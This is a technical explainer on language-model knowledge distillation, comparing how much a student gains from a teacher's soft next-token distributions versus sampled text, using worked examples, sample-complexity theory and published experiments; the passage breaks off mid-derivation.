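# How much soft logit targets add to language model distillation beyond sampled text

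## What a student can learn from: text, log-probabilities and full distributions

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small model that behaves like a large one but costs less to run. The student need not be smaller, though. *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026), a review of 105 papers on distillation for machine translation, found that teacher and student had the same number of parameters in almost half of them. A student language model can train on text the teacher wrote, just as it would on human writing, or on the probabilities the teacher computed at each point in its writing for every word it might have chosen.

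The difference matters to companies that sell access to a model through an API (an interface through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives answers). These companies decide whether customers receive text alone or text with some of the probabilities. Some customers use what they receive to build a competing model without permission, which is known as adversarial distillation. If the probabilities help a student a lot, a company can slow such copying by withholding them. If they help only a little, withholding them mainly inconveniences customers who had other uses for them.

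### From scores to a single word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

q(k) = exp(z(k) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

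Here z(k) is the logit of token k, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, normally 1.

Given the prefix "The weather tomorrow will be", a teacher with a vocabulary of four tokens might produce logits of 3.555 for *sunny*, 2.303 for *cloudy*, 1.386 for *windy* and 0 for *frosty*. The exponentials of these logits are 35, 10, 4 and 1, which add up to 50, so the probabilities are 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens them to 0.49, 0.26, 0.17 and 0.08. Lowering it towards zero moves nearly all the probability to *sunny*.

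The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix and starts again. A customer who reads *sunny* in the finished text cannot tell whether the teacher gave it a probability of 0.70 or 0.99.

Some APIs also return log-probabilities, or logprobs, which are the logarithms of the probabilities. The logprob of *sunny* is ln 0.70, or −0.357. At any position, a token's logprob equals its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens (here ln 50, or 3.912). A complete list of logprobs is therefore as good as the logits for training a student.

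### Hard targets and soft targets

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the student improves. When the target is one token y, the hard-target loss is

L(hard) = −ln p(y)

where p is the student's probability. When the target is the teacher's whole distribution q, the soft-target loss is

L(soft) = −Σₖ q(k) ln p(k)

Let the student give the four tokens 0.60, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10. It undervalues *cloudy* and overvalues *windy* and *frosty*.

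| Token | Teacher | Student | Hard-target loss if this token is the target | Push on the student's logit, soft target | Push on the student's logit, hard target *sunny* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.511 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| cloudy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.303 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| windy | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.609 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| frosty | 0.02 | 0.10 | 2.303 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

The soft-target loss is 0.70 × 0.511 + 0.20 × 2.303 + 0.08 × 1.609 + 0.02 × 2.303, which comes to 0.993. The average hard-target loss approaches the same value over many draws from the teacher.

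The soft and hard targets differ on any single draw. The last two columns show the target probability minus the student's probability, and the sign shows which way a training step moves each logit. The soft target correctly raises *cloudy*. The hard target *sunny*, which the teacher draws seven times in ten, lowers *cloudy*, and only a draw of *cloudy* (a push of +0.90) corrects the error. Fifty draws at this prefix would give about 35 *sunny*, 10 *cloudy*, 4 *windy* and 1 *frosty*, and the student could estimate the teacher's distribution from those counts. But a long prefix rarely appears twice in a training set, so in practice the student gets one draw per prefix and must pool what it learns across similar prefixes.

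Trainers often combine the two losses. In the form that Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, describe as common practice, the mixture is

L = (1 − α) L(hard) + α L(soft)

where α lies between 0 and 1 and the hard target is usually the word in the original training data. With α at 0.5 and *sunny* as the word in the data, the loss in the example is 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.993, or 0.752. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, read the hard term as fitting the observed data and the soft term as a pull towards the teacher, with a weight that sets how strong the pull is.

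### Where the idea came from

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil showed in 2006 that a single small model can be trained to reproduce what a large collection of models has learned. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the word "distillation" and the usual method. Its argument concerned classifiers, which choose one label for an input. A good image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a low probability, but a far higher one than "carrot". The relative probabilities of the wrong answers reflect how the model generalises, and the label alone doesn't include them.

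A very confident teacher gives wrong answers probabilities so close to zero that they barely affect the student's loss, even though the ratios between them are informative. For example, one handwritten 2 might have a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 might have the reverse, and the ratio shows which digit each 2 resembles. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature T of both models during training, which makes the small probabilities large enough to affect the loss, and set the student's temperature back to 1 afterwards. Raising T shrinks the soft targets' gradients by a factor of about T², so they multiplied those gradients by T² whenever they also used hard targets. At very high temperatures, the method amounts to matching the two models' logits by least squares, provided each model's logits average zero.

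A classifier makes one prediction per input, while a language model makes a sequence of predictions, each depending on the words before it. In their work on machine translation, Kim and Rush identified two things a student could therefore match.

Word-level distillation applies the soft-target loss at every position of a sentence from the training data and adds up the results. The teacher supplies a distribution for each next word, so this is the method that needs soft targets. "Token-level distillation" is now the better name because modern vocabularies consist largely of word pieces.

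Their sequence-level distillation treats each complete sentence as one possible output and tries to match the teacher's distribution over sentences:

L(sequence) = −Σₜ q(t) ln p(t)

where t now runs over whole sentences. Nobody can compute this sum. Even the four-token vocabulary allows more than a million sentences of ten tokens, and Kim and Rush's English–German models had vocabularies of 50,000 words. They replaced the teacher's distribution with a single sentence, the best one that a beam search could find (a search that extends several promising partial sentences in parallel). The loss then shrinks to −ln p(ŷ), where ŷ is the teacher's sentence, and this is just the hard-target loss summed over the sentence's tokens. The recipe has three steps: train a teacher, have it translate the training set, and train the student on the translations. No probability passes from one model to the other.

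A single sentence seems to represent a whole distribution poorly, as Kim and Rush acknowledged. In their German–English case, a single output held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. They also noted that one could sample sentences from the teacher instead. Because the logarithm of a sentence's probability is a sum over its tokens, the hard-target loss at each position, averaged over the teacher's random draws, equals the soft-target loss, just as both calculations gave 0.993 in the weather example. With unlimited data, a student trained on sampled text therefore has the same objective as one trained on full distributions over the same kind of text, but the full distributions give a less noisy signal per token.

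That equivalence holds only if the teacher samples at temperature 1. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) treats Kim and Rush's method as ordinary distillation over sentences with the temperature taken to zero. A teacher that always wrote its most likely word would answer *sunny* every time, so *cloudy* would never appear in the student's training data, however many times the teacher was sampled.

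The terminology has since become inconsistent. Token-level distillation is also called soft or white-box distillation, and training on the teacher's text is also called hard-label, black-box or text-only distillation. De Gibert and colleagues record "offline" as a name for training on generated text, whereas *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "offline distillation" for recording the teacher's full logits in advance. Lambert (2026) observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "distillation" in everyday use covers any use of a stronger model's outputs to train a smaller one. A report that one company distilled another's model therefore doesn't establish whether it had access to any of that model's probabilities.

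### Which mismatch to penalise, and on whose text

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and its value generally changes if the two are swapped. Forward KL, Σ q ln(q/p), averages over the teacher's distribution q, so it is large when the student's distribution p gives too little probability to words that are likely under the teacher. In the example it is 0.141, and its largest term comes from *cloudy*. Adding the teacher's entropy, a measure of its distribution's spread that is 0.852 here, gives the soft-target loss of 0.993. The student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so minimising forward KL also minimises the soft-target loss.

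Reverse KL averages over the student's distribution, Σ p ln(p/q), and penalises the student for giving high probability to words the teacher considers unlikely. Here it is 0.182, and its largest term comes from *windy*. When a student is too small to copy the teacher exactly, forward KL tends to make it spread probability over everything the teacher might produce, while reverse KL tends to concentrate it on the teacher's most likely outputs. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) uses the usual labels for these behaviours, mode-covering and mode-seeking.

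The direction of the KL divergence affects what a trainer has to obtain. Forward KL averages over the teacher's words, so text sampled from the teacher is enough to estimate the soft-target loss, which is the part of forward KL that the student can reduce. Reverse KL needs the teacher's probabilities for words that the *student* picks, which the teacher's text doesn't include.

Exposure bias is the extra error that appears when a student trained on the teacher's text has to continue from its own. The teacher wrote every prefix the student sees in training. At inference, the student's first mistake creates a prefix unlike any in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

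On-policy distillation is meant to address this by training the student on the teacher's scores for text the student generates. In the version Lambert describes, the signal for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student in the example generates *cloudy*, the signal is ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.693. If it generates *windy*, the signal is ln(0.08/0.20), or −0.916.

A single number of this kind gives the student little information. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that a negative score discourages a token without identifying a better one. The logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to the probability the student already gives them, so discouraging *windy* lifts the logit of *sunny* six times as much as that of *cloudy*, the word the student most undervalues. A full distribution would correct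 the probabilities of all four words at once.

### The ladder of access

*Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes three levels of access to a teacher: the sampled label alone, the label with its probability, and the probabilities of all labels. For language models, it helps to expand these to five levels by adding lists of the most likely alternatives and by distinguishing who wrote the text on which the teacher computes its probabilities.

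| Rung | What the student's trainer gets in the weather example | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text only | *sunny* | Any API |
| 2. Text with the sampled token's logprob | *sunny*, −0.357 | An API, if the provider chooses |
| 3. Text with top-k logprobs (here k = 2) | *sunny* −0.357, *cloudy* −1.609 | An API, if the provider chooses |
| 4. Full distributions on the teacher's text | all four probabilities, after prefixes the teacher wrote | In practice, whoever holds the weights |
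| 5. Full distributions on text the student supplies | all four probabilities, after any prefix the student wrote | In practice, whoever holds the weights |

A top-k list omits some of the probability. With two tokens listed, *windy* and *frosty* share the missing 0.10, and the trainer has to decide how to handle it. Song and Zheng list the options: ignore the missing part, rescale the listed probabilities to sum to one (0.78 and 0.22 here), or pool the rest into a single bucket. Each gives the student a slightly different target.

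The difference between what an API offers and what requires the weights (the model's learned parameters) is partly a matter of convenience. A provider could return the complete distribution, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that means sending 50,000 numbers for every token of an answer, and it would give an imitator everything the teacher's output layer contains. Someone who has the weights can compute the same numbers for any text.

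The top rung also combines two separate things, a full distribution and a free choice of text. A provider could accept text from customers and return one logprob per token. That would be far less than a full distribution but enough for the update Lambert describes, and an imitator might well prefer it to complete distributions on text the teacher wrote.

Providers have tended to give users less information about their models' output distributions over time. Zhao and Zhu gave three examples as of 2023. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2, so anyone could extract its logits at every position. An early version of the GPT-3 API returned the log-likelihood of each token it generated, and the GPT-4 chat API returned only the response. In 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reported that most frontier models do not expose logits, and *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*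 judged methods that need the teacher's internals impractical for models such as GPT-5.

When a student has only the teacher's sampled text, the trainer can't observe the teacher's distribution, so the soft target collapses to the one sampled token and distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The standard on-policy methods can't be used either, because they use the teacher's logits to score what the student writes (*SODA*, 2026).

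*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines a setting in which the student still gets feedback on its own answers, but the trainer has to build that feedback from the teacher's text. With access to text alone, the trainer can't read the teacher's preferences directly but can try to infer them.

When a company returns only text from its model, anyone trying to imitate the model has only that text to train a student on. How much does the student lose without log-probabilities or full distributions?

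## Theory: how many samples a full distribution saves

With unlimited text from a teacher writing at temperature 1, the student loses nothing, because the average hard-target loss equals the soft-target loss, as it did in the weather example. The general case takes two lines. Let s be a prefix, ρ(s) the share of training positions at which it occurs, a the token the teacher draws there, and q and p the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The hard-target loss, averaged over everything the teacher might write, is

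E[−ln p(a|s)] = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ q(a|s) × (−ln p(a|s))

= Σₛ ρ(s) × [H(q(·|s)) + KL(q(·|s) ‖ p(·|s))]

The first line is the soft-target loss averaged over prefixes. The second line splits it into the teacher's entropy H, which the student cannot change, and forward KL. All three quantities are therefore minimized by the same student, even when the student is too small to copy the teacher.

Soft targets therefore change how quickly a student reaches its goal, but not the goal itself. The push that a single draw gives the student's logits equals the soft-target push plus random noise that averages zero. The expected squared length of that noise is 1 − Σₖ q(k)², which is 0.463 in the weather example. The soft-target push has a squared length of only 0.041, so by this measure one draw of *sunny* or *cloudy* contains about eleven times as much noise as signal. More text averages the noise away, and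 the practical question is how much more text is needed.

### Three rates for three kinds of access

Zhao and Zhu answered that question for a teacher simple enough to analyse completely: a table with S inputs (prefixes) and A possible labels (tokens). The student sees n independent input–label pairs. Its error is its total variation distance from the teacher, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, averaged over inputs. This distance ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0.20 for the student in the weather example. For each kind of access, Zhao and Zhu proved how fast the error can fall for the hardest possible teacher, and found a training method that achieves that rate.

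The sample counts below are for 1,000 prefixes and a vocabulary of 50,000, with constants set to one and logarithmic factors ignored.

| What the student gets with each sampled token | Worst-case error | Samples for an error of 0.1 | Samples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | √(SA/n) | 5 billion | 500 billion |
| That token's probability | SA/n | 500 million | 5 billion |
| The full distribution | S/n | 10,000 | 100,000 |

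A student that sees only sampled text can do no better than estimate the teacher's next-token probabilities from observed frequencies. If n draws are spread over S prefixes, each prefix receives about n/S of them. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many draws.

If the teacher also provides the probability of each sampled token, one occurrence is enough to learn that probability exactly. The remaining error comes from tokens that have not yet appeared. After m draws at one prefix, a token with probability q is still missing with probability (1 − q)^m, so its expected contribution to the error is q(1 − q)^m. This is at most roughly 1/(2.7m) for any q, because a common token has probably appeared by then and a rare one adds little error. Summing over A tokens gives an error of order A/m, which is SA/n when m = n/S.

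A full distribution gives the student all A next-token probabilities the first time a prefix appears. The remaining error comes only from prefixes missing from the training data. Applying the same argument to prefixes instead of tokens gives an error of S/n, which no longer includes the vocabulary size.

These are worst cases. For text alone, the worst case in Zhao and Zhu's proof is a teacher that spreads its probability almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, with slight differences within pairs of tokens that the student must detect. Real language models usually favour a small number of tokens, so the figure of five billion greatly overstates the extra sampling needed without probabilities.

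### Why the obvious loss fails in the middle case

If a trainer receives the teacher's probability for each sampled token and uses it as a weight, minimising −Σᵢ q(aᵢ|sᵢ) ln p(aᵢ|sᵢ) over the sampled pairs, the loss counts that probability twice, because the teacher already draws each token in proportion to q. Zhao and Zhu proved that at a single prefix the student then converges to q² rescaled to sum to one. The weighting can seem reasonable because the loss looks like the soft-target loss with most of its terms missing.

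In the weather example the rescaled squares are 0.913 for *sunny*, 0.075 for *cloudy*, 0.012 for *windy* and 0.001 for *frosty*. This is the distribution the teacher would have at temperature 0.5, and no amount of data corrects the error. The trained student ends up 0.21 away from the teacher, slightly further than before training. The loss avoids this error only if the teacher puts all its probability on one token or spreads it evenly over all the tokens.

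Their remedy is to compare log-probabilities directly, with the loss

½ Σᵢ [ln p(aᵢ|sᵢ) − ln q(aᵢ|sᵢ)]²

The squared-error loss is zero when the student matches the teacher on every token it has seen, regardless of how often each token appeared. In a simulation with 100 inputs and 25 labels, the student trained with weighted cross-entropy failed to converge, while those trained with squared error, on text alone, or on the full distribution all converged. With the wrong loss, a student trained on logprobs can therefore do worse than one trained only on text.

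### Where the saving falls

If a teacher gives one token a probability of 0.9 after some prefix, a student that estimates this probability by counting 100 draws will have a typical error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 0.03. Counting would need 10,000 draws to reduce the error to 0.003. A soft target gives the exact probability in one visit to the prefix.

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.999, the typical error after 100 draws is √(0.999 × 0.001 / 100) ≈ 0.003. Even a single draw will almost always be that token, so the full distribution adds very little.

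So the saving is concentrated at uncertain tokens. Zhao and Zhu's own refinement of the text-only rate supports this. Instead of assuming the hardest teacher, it bounds the expected error by a quantity of order

√(ξSA/n) + S/n

where ξ is twice the gap between 1 and the top token's probability, measured at the teacher's most uncertain prefix. If that top probability is 0.9, ξ is 0.2; if it is 0.999, ξ is 0.002. The first term is then ten times smaller, and a student needs a hundred times fewer samples to bring it to a given level. Once ξ is as small as 1/n, the whole bound falls in proportion to 1/n, as it does for a student with full distributions.

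The weakness of ξ is that a single highly uncertain prefix sets it for the entire table. An earlier step in Zhao and Zhu's proof is more informative because each prefix contributes to the error separately, through q(1 − q) summed over prefixes and tokens. This term is 0.09 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.001 for one with probability 0.999. In a long answer with mostly near-certain tokens and a few real choices, nearly all the sampling error would come from the choices.

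One objection is that total variation gives small probabilities little weight by construction. At the 0.999 prefix, nine in ten samples of 100 draws would contain none of the alternatives, so the student would learn nothing from them about which alternatives the teacher prefers. If Hinton and colleagues' argument about the value of the ratios between small probabilities also holds for language models, total variation understates what text leaves out. For reproducing the teacher's ordinary output, however, total variation seems the fairer measure, because an alternative that the teacher writes once in a thousand times rarely affects an answer.

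### The variance account

The most common explanation of why soft targets help comes from classification and predates the sample-counting results. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical perspective on distillation*, considered an ideal "Bayes teacher", whose outputs are the true probabilities of each class given the input. Training on these probabilities and training on observed labels give the same loss on average, but the first has the lower variance. As *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out, this follows directly from the law of total variance:

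Var(loss) = E[Var(loss | input)] + Var(E[loss | input])

The first term is the variation from randomly drawing a label, which soft targets remove. The second is the variation between easy and hard inputs, which remains. For the weather prefix, the hard-target loss has a standard deviation of 0.76 across labels drawn from the teacher, while the soft-target loss is constant.

Lower variance matters because of how it enters the guarantee on a student's performance on new inputs. In the version that *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) restates, the gap between a classifier's true loss and its loss on n training examples is at most of order

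√(V × c/n) + c/n

where V is the variance of the loss across the examples and c grows with the richness of the class of models. This has the same shape as Zhao and Zhu's refined bound. Noise governs a slow term that falls with the square root of n, and a fast term remains when the noise is gone.

Menon and colleagues take the true probabilities to be those of the world, which a real teacher only estimates, so its mistakes bias the student. This leads to their trade-off between bias and variance, and explains why the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one to learn from. When the goal is to copy a model, the teacher's distribution is correct by definition, and text sampled from it at temperature 1 is an unbiased record of it. Zhao and Zhu accordingly treat the teacher's probabilities as the true ones. Menon and colleagues compare a teacher's probabilities with labels from the world,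 so evidence from that comparison does not show directly how much a student copying the teacher gains from those probabilities over text sampled from the same teacher.

### Students that cannot match the teacher

Zhao and Zhu's student has a separate entry for every prefix and can represent any teacher exactly. Real students are often too small for that. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) studied such students in generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. The teacher sees all the input features, and the student sees only some. They proved that stochastic gradient descent (training by small steps on random examples) converges to the same solution with soft targets as with sampled labels. Soft targets reduce the random error along the way, unless the labels have no randomness.

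The size of the gain can be seen in a single yes-or-no prediction. Let the teacher's probability be q and that of the best available student be p, and let y be 1 or 0, drawn according to q. Then

E[(p − y)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

With sampled labels, the gradient noise is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², where q is the teacher's probability, p is the student's, and |p − q| is the student's unavoidable misfit. With soft targets, only (p − q)² remains. If q is 0.9 and the misfit is 0.1 everywhere, the noise is 0.10 with sampled labels and 0.01 with soft targets, so a student trained only on text needs about ten times as many examples for the same precision. If the misfit is 0.3, it needs only twice as many. At q = 0.999 and a misfit of 0.1, it needs about 1.1 times as many.

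When a student can't match its teacher, its error with soft targets also falls with the square root of the number of examples. Soft targets then reduce the error by a constant factor, without the faster rate in Zhao and Zhu's table. That factor is largest for students that can nearly match the teacher, and Xie and colleagues did find in synthetic data that the advantage grew with both the student's size and the randomness of the labels.

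They also tested the prediction on language, using a GPT-2 medium model to sort text from C4, a large collection of web pages, by how uncertain the model's next-token predictions were. On each portion they trained a GPT-2 small student, either on the actual text or on the distributions of a GPT-2 medium teacher. The distilled student reached a given validation loss in fewer steps on every portion, and its lead was largest on the most uncertain text. This agrees with the theory, but the hard targets were human-written tokens, so the comparison includes any difference between the teacher and the web as well as the effect of replacing a sample with its distribution.

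Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation speeds up optimisation but does not improve generalisation, which seems to contradict Menon and colleagues. Much of the disagreement comes from what data the teacher trained on. In Xie and colleagues' analysis of a fixed dataset, the teacher has trained on the same examples as the student, so its probabilities add no information beyond those examples. A commercial model has trained on far more than the transcripts an imitator collects from it, so its probabilities do add information. If transcripts are scarce, that information can improve the student's generalisation as well as its training speed.

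### Fewer neurons

A different claim is that soft targets let a student be smaller. *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (Mandal, Lin and Srikant, 2024) studies a binary classifier with one hidden layer. It bounds the number of neurons needed to keep the average classification error on the training data below ε. The bound is on the order of 1/(γ²ε) for soft-label training and (1/γ⁴) ln(1/ε) for hard-label training. The margin γ measures how cleanly the classes separate in the features of an extremely wide network.

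With constants dropped, a margin of 0.05 and a target error of 0.1 give a bound of 4,000 neurons for soft labels and about 370,000 for hard labels. For well-separated data, the hard-label bound can be smaller. At a margin of 0.5 and a target error of 0.01, it is about 74 neurons, compared with 400 for soft labels.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. The teacher is the infinitely wide limit of the student's own architecture, training adjusts only the hidden layer, and after every step the algorithm pulls each neuron's weights back to within a fixed distance of their starting values. Most of the result comes from how far the weights must move. Under the paper's assumptions, the teacher's probabilities all lie between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the student can match them with small weight changes. Matching a hard label requires a probability of 1, so the weights must move farther, and the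 proof needs more neurons for its analysis to hold over that distance.

Both figures are also upper bounds on the number of neurons needed, so comparing them cannot establish that hard-label training needs more. The experiments do suggest that it does, at least for tiny networks. On a task of telling the handwritten digits 5 to 9 from 0 to 4, a student with four hidden neurons reached 88.84% accuracy with hard labels and 95.62% with soft labels from a 512-neuron teacher. With eight neurons, the accuracies were 95.77% and 96.58%. Removing the easily confused digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 narrowed the gap at four neurons from 6.8 points to 2.8.

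This result has limited relevance to copying a language model, because it compares soft targets with the correct classes rather than with labels sampled from the teacher. If the teacher gave the correct class a probability of 0.7, a sampled label would be wrong three times in ten, and over many samples these labels would pull the student towards 0.7, just as the soft label does. The equivalence at the start of this discussion rules out a similar difference between soft targets and unlimited sampled text.

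### What the tables leave out

Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷ prefixes. With S that large, all three of Zhao and Zhu's worst-case rates exceed 1, so they provide no guarantee. A table given the full distribution at a million prefixes has no information about any other prefix because, unlike a real student, it cannot generalize across similar prefixes.

Linear models give a simple example of a student that generalises. *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (2021) shows that a linear student copies a linear teacher perfectly once it has as many soft-labelled examples as the input has dimensions. Each soft label gives the teacher's exact score for one input, which is one equation in the unknown weights, and enough equations determine all of them. A sampled label gives only one noisy bit. The number of soft labels needed therefore depends on something like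 the number of parameters rather than the number of prefixes. But the copy is perfect because teacher and student have the same form. A small transformer imitating a large one generalises imperfectly, and it may go wrong on new prefixes even if it has the teacher's exact distribution on every old one.

The assumption of independent samples is less of a problem, since Zhao and Zhu extend their results to mildly dependent pairs, but successive tokens of one answer depend strongly on each other. All the bounds also measure the student on inputs from the same source as its training data, so they don't account for exposure bias.

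Zhao and Zhu also note that their bounds don't account for any skill the student has before distillation, and nearly every student in practice has some. A pretrained student already predicts most tokens about as well as its teacher, so it has less to learn from any target. But as the remaining error shrinks, the randomness of a single sampled token grows relative to it, so text-only training needs a larger multiple of the examples that training on full distributions would need to close the gap.

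## Controlled comparisons on the teacher's own text

The simplest way to measure what soft targets add is to train the same student twice on the same teacher-generated text, once on the sampled tokens and once on the teacher's next-token distributions. Many published comparisons also change something else, such as the text itself in the best-known early one.

### Translation

Kim and Rush trained a small English–German translation model in several ways and scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. When the student always wrote its most likely next word, it scored 14.7 after training on human translations alone. Soft targets on the same translations raised the score to 15.4. Training on sentences the teacher had written, without its probabilities, raised it to 18.9, and combining the two methods gave 18.7. With a beam search five sentences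 wide, the four students scored 17.6, 17.7, 19.0 and 18.9 respectively.

Training on the teacher's text helped the student far more than training on its word-level distributions. But the distributions came from positions in human sentences, while the text came from a search for the teacher's best sentence, which removes most of the variety in how the teacher might translate. The student trained on that text gave its likeliest translation 16.9% of its probability on average, compared with 0.9% for the student trained on human text. Because its probability was so concentrated, always picking the likeliest word barely hurt its translations. That explains why its lead over the student trained on human text was 4.2 points without beam search and only 1.4 points with it.

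Later translation work supports this reading. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* studied models that produce all the words of a sentence at once, and found that the teacher's translations helped them by being less varied than human ones. The best level of simplicity depended on the student's capacity. A teacher that samples at temperature 1 doesn't simplify its text this way, so the translation results are a poor guide to how well a student would learn from ordinary chatbot samples.

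### Same text, different targets

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) compared training targets for language models on the same text. Each teacher answered a set of prompts, with about 66,000 for general reasoning, 50,000 for maths and 156,526 for coding. Copies of the student then trained on those answers with hard targets, soft targets (forward KL), or a mixture of the two. Training used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, and made two passes over the data, or one for coding.

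The main suite has seven teacher–student pairs, and the paper adds two more as a check. The scores below are average accuracies in percent. The average for the general pairs covers multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), hard reasoning puzzles (BBH), school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions that require applying a theorem (TheoremQA). The maths average covers three benchmarks, and the coding average covers four.

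| Teacher → student | Before training | Hard targets | Soft targets | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 1B | 14.40 | 16.42 | 23.25 | 26.27 |
| Gemma 3 4B → 1B | 9.76 | 11.16 | 14.80 | 15.21 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 0.5B | 24.99 | 24.76 | 31.20 | 34.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 1.5B | 41.47 | 42.79 | 46.08 | 47.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 3B | 44.39 | 52.45 | 51.87 | 55.16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B → 1.5B | not given | 52.41 | 53.46 | 55.71 |
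| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B → 1.3B | 42.26 | 44.66 | 46.76 | 47.89 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → 3B (added) | 44.39 | 51.0 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B → 1.5B (added) | not given | 54.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

Soft targets beat hard targets in seven of the nine pairs, and the median advantage is 2.1 points. The results range from a 6.8-point advantage for soft targets with Llama to a 1.1-point disadvantage with the Qwen coding model. Mixing soft and hard targets also requires the teacher's distributions, and a student trained on text alone scores 0.8 to 9.9 points below the best mixture.

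Several features of the experiment make the larger figures less reliable than they look. Before training, the 1B Llama student scored 19.78% on MMLU and the Gemma student scored 15.94%, although guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%. A model can only score well below that if many of its answers don't count, and the benchmark accepted an answer only if the student put a single letter inside a prescribed box. After training on hard targets, both students were still below 25% (Llama at 22.54%, Gemma at 18.11%). Soft targets brought Llama to 33.13% and Gemma to 24.05%. For these two pairs, the scores probably measure in good part whether the student learned to finish an answer in the required format.

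The Qwen students are more informative, at least on MMLU, where all of them started far above chance. Even there, hard targets lowered the smallest student's score from 44.67% to 36.83%, while soft targets lowered it only to 43.19%.

The coding results rest on few problems. HumanEval, one of the four coding benchmarks, has 164, of which the DeepSeek student solved 58 with hard targets, 63 with soft targets and 68 with the mixture. HumanEval+, another of the four, uses the same problems with stricter tests, so it adds little independent evidence.

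Wang and colleagues report means over five seeds, with a spread for most scores. The teachers' scores have spreads too, even though the teachers weren't trained in these experiments, so the seeds appear to vary only the sampling of answers during evaluation. If so, the spreads don't measure how much the scores would change if the students were retrained, and differences of a point or less, such as the one between hard and soft targets for the 3B Qwen student, are weak evidence. The consistent direction of the differences across pairs is better evidence than any single gap.

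The "best mixture" column also has an advantage, because for several pairs it shows the best of five variants, chosen using the same scores shown in the column. The simplest variant, which mixes the two losses with a fixed weight, scored 24.23 on the Llama pair and 53.56 on the 3B Qwen pair. Those scores are 1.0 and 1.7 points above soft targets alone, compared with 3.0 and 3.3 points for the best mixture.

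With the teacher's distributions, the trainer can also choose among losses that text alone doesn't allow, and this choice matters about as much as having the distributions. The 3B Qwen student was the one general-reasoning case where hard targets beat forward KL. For that student, reverse KL scored 52.90 and a more flexible divergence scored 53.21, both slightly above the 52.45 from hard targets. For maths, reverse KL scored 47.70, almost six points below forward KL and worse than training on the text alone.

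### Why a noisier target might teach better

The mixture is a problem for the variance account, under which it should never beat soft targets alone. Adding a sampled token to the soft target leaves the average target unchanged and restores some of the noise that soft targets remove. In the fixed weights that Wang and colleagues list, the mixture for the Llama, Gemma and smallest Qwen students put 95% of the weight on the soft target, which restores only 0.25% of the noise variance of a hard target. For the DeepSeek student, it put 10% of the weight on the soft target, which leaves 81% of that variance, and the mixture still beat hard targets by more than three points.

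Their explanation starts from a second measurement. During training, on text the teacher wrote, students trained on the mixture matched the teacher's distributions less closely than students trained on soft targets alone. On text the students wrote themselves, they matched the teacher more closely. The difference between those two errors is the exposure bias:

EB = (average forward KL on the student's own text) − (average forward KL on the teacher's text)

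If the total error on the student's own text falls while the error on the teacher's text rises, exposure bias must have fallen by more than the second error rose. The theory is needed only to explain why a hard target would reduce exposure bias.

#### Local risk

Wang and colleagues propose that a deviation does more harm at some positions in an answer than at others. They call a position a "bridge" if the next token must be exact, such as an operator in a calculation, and a "garden" if many tokens would be acceptable, such as the choice between "excellent" and "great".

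The formal version uses a thought experiment. Let the teacher write everything, except that whenever it reaches a particular prefix s, it must write a particular token a. The local risk of a at s is the resulting change in the student's imitation error, divided by how often the prefix occurs:

κ(a|s) = [L(text with a forced at s) − L(teacher's ordinary text)] / d(s)

Here L is the student's average forward KL from the teacher on the given text, and d(s) is the share of positions at which s occurs. They prove that this equals Q(s,a) − Q̄(s). Q(s,a) is the student's expected total error over an answer in which a follows s, and Q̄(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over the tokens the teacher might write after s.

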